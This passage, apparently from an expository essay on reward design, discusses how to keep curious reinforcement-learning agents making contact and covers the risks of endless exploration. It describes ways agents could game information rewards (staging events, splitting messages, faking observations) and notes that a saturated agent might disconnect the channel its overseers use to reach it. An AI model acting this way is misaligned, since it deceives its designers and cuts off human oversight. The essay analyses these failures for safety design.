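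Another way to limit the reward for contact is to phase it out. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems with a tool that runs code. Without a reward for using the tool, the model soon stopped writing code because its code kept failing. With a constant reward, it made so many calls that it ran out of room to submit an answer, and its accuracy fell. A reward that faded during training avoided both problems. Fading works here because correct answers still earn a task reward. A purely curious agent has no task reward, so a fading reward for contact would only delay when it stops making contact.

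The models in both experiments had tasks, and they stopped using their tools because tool use went badly, not because they had nothing left to learn, so the results apply to saturated agents only by analogy.

### Paying for verified information

A designer can avoid paying for pings by rewarding only contact that brings in information someone can check. *CIGPO* (2026) does this for language models that read evidence over several turns. The reward for each turn before the last is

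log *p*(correct answer | evidence after the turn) − log *p*(correct answer | evidence before the turn)

where *p* comes from a frozen copy of the model. A ping leaves the evidence unchanged, so it earns nothing. Because training doesn't alter the frozen copy, the model can't increase its reward by learning to be less sure of itself. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) uses a similar difference to reward questions, but calculates it from the agent's own beliefs.

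This reward falls to zero once the evidence has settled the answer, so it isn't a floor. Multiplying it by five would make the agent go out whenever 5*G* > *c*, but *G* would still fall to zero in a fixed world. A reward that does this is reasonable if the aim is to keep the agent informed. If people want regular contact for another reason, they need another way to ensure it.

Agents could still game a reward for verified information in several ways:

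- **Losing information and regaining it.** As *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out, misleading text can make the actual gain negative. Suppose the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then recovers. The agent loses one bit and regains it, for a total of zero. If the designer counts losses as zero, the agent earns one bit each time and can alternate between misleading text and corrections forever.
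- **Splitting messages.** Suppose the agent gets 0.2 for each exchange that brings in at least 0.05 bits, and each exchange costs 0.1. Collecting one bit in a single exchange nets 1.1. Collecting it in twenty exchanges nets 3.
- **Making the news.** An agent could knock over a chair in the corridor and then go out to observe it. The frozen copy didn't know about the chair, so the agent earns a reward for something it already knew.

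The agent might also fake its observations. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent has a reason not to tamper with them, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says this holds only if the agent can't produce random observations itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) says that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs. The designer therefore needs a record the agent can't alter, such as footage from a separate camera.

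Verification is harder if nobody knows the correct answer. A related method rewards each turn for how much it raises the chance of success, but according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), it needs a reliable estimate of that chance. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses another language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and penalizes only the unnecessary ones. This discourages pings but gives a withdrawn agent no reason to return, since an agent that makes no calls is never penalized.

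Other designs attach conditions to the reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds 0.5 percent of the answer's reward for each tool call, up to 30 calls, so a worthless answer earns no bonus. But an agent that already knows the answer could make 30 pointless searches. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes excess calls and is the only one of these designs that gives the full reward for making no calls when none are needed. It relies on examples for which the designer already knows which calls are needed, and nobody may know that in advance when an agent is deciding whether to check the corridor.

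### A minimum rate of exploration

A designer can also make the agent act at random on a fixed share of steps, whatever reward it expects. If an agent with two options does this on 2 percent of steps, it opens the door once every 100 steps on average, however large the contact penalty *c* is. With *c* at 0.05, this lowers its reward by an average of 0.0005 per step.

Random exploration becomes much less useful with more options. With 100 options, the same agent opens the door only once every 5,000 steps. It also rarely gets far, because it turns back as soon as it can choose for itself. If the library is three steps away, the agent has to pick the right random action three times in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, so the probability of all three is 1 in 125 billion. A designer who wants the agent to reach the library should make it complete whole trips.

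A fixed exploration rate has an advantage over one that falls towards zero, which can miss events that become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues note that even basic random exploration can be enough in the long run in simple worlds where the present state contains everything relevant. But if an agent explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, and the corridor contains something new only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will look on only one of these occasions on average (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1). With a fixed rate of 1 percent, it would catch about one in a hundred of them indefinitely.

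### A minimum of randomness

Instead of a minimum rate, the designer can require the agent's policy to stay random. The usual measure is the entropy of its choice of action:

*H* = −Σ π(*a*) log₂ π(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. An agent that opens the door on 1 percent of steps and otherwise stays in has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If these are its only options, a minimum of 0.08 bits prevents it from staying in on more than 99 percent of steps. With more options, the same minimum guarantees nothing about contact. An agent that never leaves the room but chooses at random among 1,024 ways of arranging the furniture has an entropy of 10 bits.

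Entropy has become a major concern in training language models, because reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work that fitted the relation

*R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*

where *R* is performance and *a* and *b* are constants. According to this formula, performance improves as entropy falls, up to a maximum of *b* − *a* when the entropy is zero. A model that loses its randomness early therefore reaches its limit early.

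Too much randomness is also a problem. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 of training and whose next two versions were too random. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) explains that too much randomness makes it hard for the model to learn from its rewards, because noise obscures what they should teach it. It also reports that a popular fix for collapse, which lets training raise the probability of unlikely words faster, doesn't prevent progress from stalling later.

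There is good evidence that controlling entropy can help models learn. The methods in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outperformed their baselines on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents. But Qin and colleagues consider entropy control fragile for agents that act over many turns, because unfamiliar responses from the environment already make these agents less certain. These results concern learning and task performance, so they don't show whether a model would stay in contact if it were free to stop.

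*CE-GPPO* (2025) describes a common approach that adds entropy, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the training objective. This encourages randomness but sets no strict minimum. For a single choice, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to e^(reward/α), if entropy is in nats. With α at 0.05, an agent that loses 0.1 reward by going out still does so 12 percent of the time. If it loses 0.5, it goes out about once in 22,000 steps.

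### A preference for contact or novelty

A designer could build in a preference for contact. This preference acts like the reward *f* in the agent's calculation, so the agent still prefers pings to more demanding exchanges. The agent may also be able to satisfy the preference without outside contact. In the example with expected free energy, a radio in the room was enough for the agent that preferred noise.

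Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* attributes to people a preference for steady novelty. An agent with this preference would find identical pings unattractive, but it could satisfy the preference by shuffling cards. The designer would have to specify where the novelty must come from, and the agent would still run out of novelty if that source stopped changing.

Letting the agent become satisfied with a limited amount of contact may help. Suppose the first conversation with a person each day earns a reward of 0.3 and further conversations that day earn nothing. If every conversation also carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent has one a day and has no reason to send a thousand messages. It might still choose the shortest conversation that counts, so this limits empty contact without preventing it. Such preferences have so far only been proposed as a way to prevent withdrawal.

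### Contact from outside

An agent stays in a no-contact equilibrium because contact isn't rewarding enough and no news reaches it. Adding a reward for contact changes the first condition. People can change the second by contacting the agent on a schedule, for example by opening a window every morning or sending it the latest footage from the corridor. This works no matter how little reward the agent expects. By contrast, Mentee decides for itself when to defer to its mentor, and it defers less and less often.

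The agent may still not respond. News brings the agent out only by raising the expected *r* above *c*, and an agent that is nearly certain the outside is dangerous may stay inside no matter what it sees. People who only need to know what the agent has observed can read its log without waiting for it to report.

A saturated agent may even have a reason to block the messages. If each one teaches it nothing and takes effort that lowers its total reward by 0.02, 100 messages lower it by 2. If disconnecting the channel would lower it by only 1, the agent would be better off disconnecting, unless it heavily discounts the future. The designer should keep the channel out of the agent's control or make the messages worth reading.

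Scheduled contact also depends on people. An operator who has heard "nothing new" every morning for a year may stop asking, so an automatic timer is safer.

### The price of never stopping

An agent that keeps exploring forever also keeps taking risks. Cohen and colleagues prove this for strongly asymptotically optimal agents, whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in every computable environment. Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to near-maximal reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption).

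Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer harm itself.

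The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan, such as climbing onto the roof, only seven times, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Imagine another world that is identical until the eighth try, which leads to maximal reward forever.
3. Since the agent never makes the eighth try, it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
4. In the imagined world, it keeps missing the maximal reward, so its performance doesn't approach the best possible. But the guarantee covers that world too, which is a contradiction.
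5. The agent must therefore try the plan infinitely often. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, its chance of survival is 37 percent after 1,000 tries and 0.0045 percent after 10,000.

The assumption matters in step 4, because an agent that already received near-maximal reward would lose almost nothing by missing the eighth try. A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but only for opportunities that keep coming up at a regular rate. Cohen and colleagues add that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling would try everything even without the assumption.

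One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out what he might be missing, whereas an agent with this guarantee would have to jump to find out.

The theorem doesn't say when destruction will happen, and there is no danger in a world where every mistake is reversible. The theorem also doesn't cover agents without the guarantee, including those that stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent, which chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. If the agent discounts each step by 10 percent, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets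 nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46, so it gives up for good. It may miss a better reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider giving up reasonable given the danger of endless exploration.

Neither a reward floor nor a fixed rate of exploration provides the guarantee, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to either. But the last step of the proof requires only endless repetition. For example, if an agent opens the door on 1 percent of steps, and each trip outside has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10 million steps is 37 percent.

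The danger depends on what kind of contact the agent has to make. With a reward floor, the agent can choose, and its preference for low-effort pings may happen to keep it safe. Forced random exploration is as likely to send it down the dangerous staircase as into the corridor. A designer who wants contact to continue forever should therefore limit it to something harmless, such as reading messages. Cohen and colleagues list other precautions, such as taking only actions that the agent can probably undo, or letting a mentor veto dangerous ones. They compare the problem to that of parents, who try to make sure that a child's mistake may break an arm but not a neck.

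### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why the agent stopped contact. Unless noted otherwise, the remedies marked as tested in the table were tested on agents that had tasks or had to act at every step. None of the experiments shows that a remedy would restore contact in a purely curious agent that was free to withdraw.

| Why contact ended | Remedy | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
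| Nothing left to learn in a fixed world | None, or scheduled contact if people need it | Proposed |
| The outside changed after the stop | A model that expects change, a fading count or a time bonus | Tested in bandits and changing mazes, with mixed results for the time bonus |
| Too few tries or bad luck | More exploration at the start, or a fixed minimum rate | More initial optimism proved to help in bandits |
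| Near-certainty that the outside is dull or dangerous | News from outside, or a cheap sensor | Proposed |
| The agent forgot an unexplored place | An archive of places it has reached | Tested in video games |
| The agent is bad at using its means of contact | Practice, with a payment that fades or stops once contact is frequent | Tested on language models by Su and colleagues and Qin and colleagues |
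| Contact costs more than it is worth to the agent | A lower cost, or a larger reward for verified information | Rewards for verified information exist for language models with tasks; as a cure for withdrawal, proposed |
| Puzzles or noise indoors pay better | Reward only for information about the outside, or removal of the indoor source | Proposed |
| An instruction to keep quiet | Removal of the instruction | Tried in OpenLife, together with other changes |
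| The other agent doesn't listen | A reward for influencing the listener, or a more patient speaker | The reward tested in small games; patience proposed |
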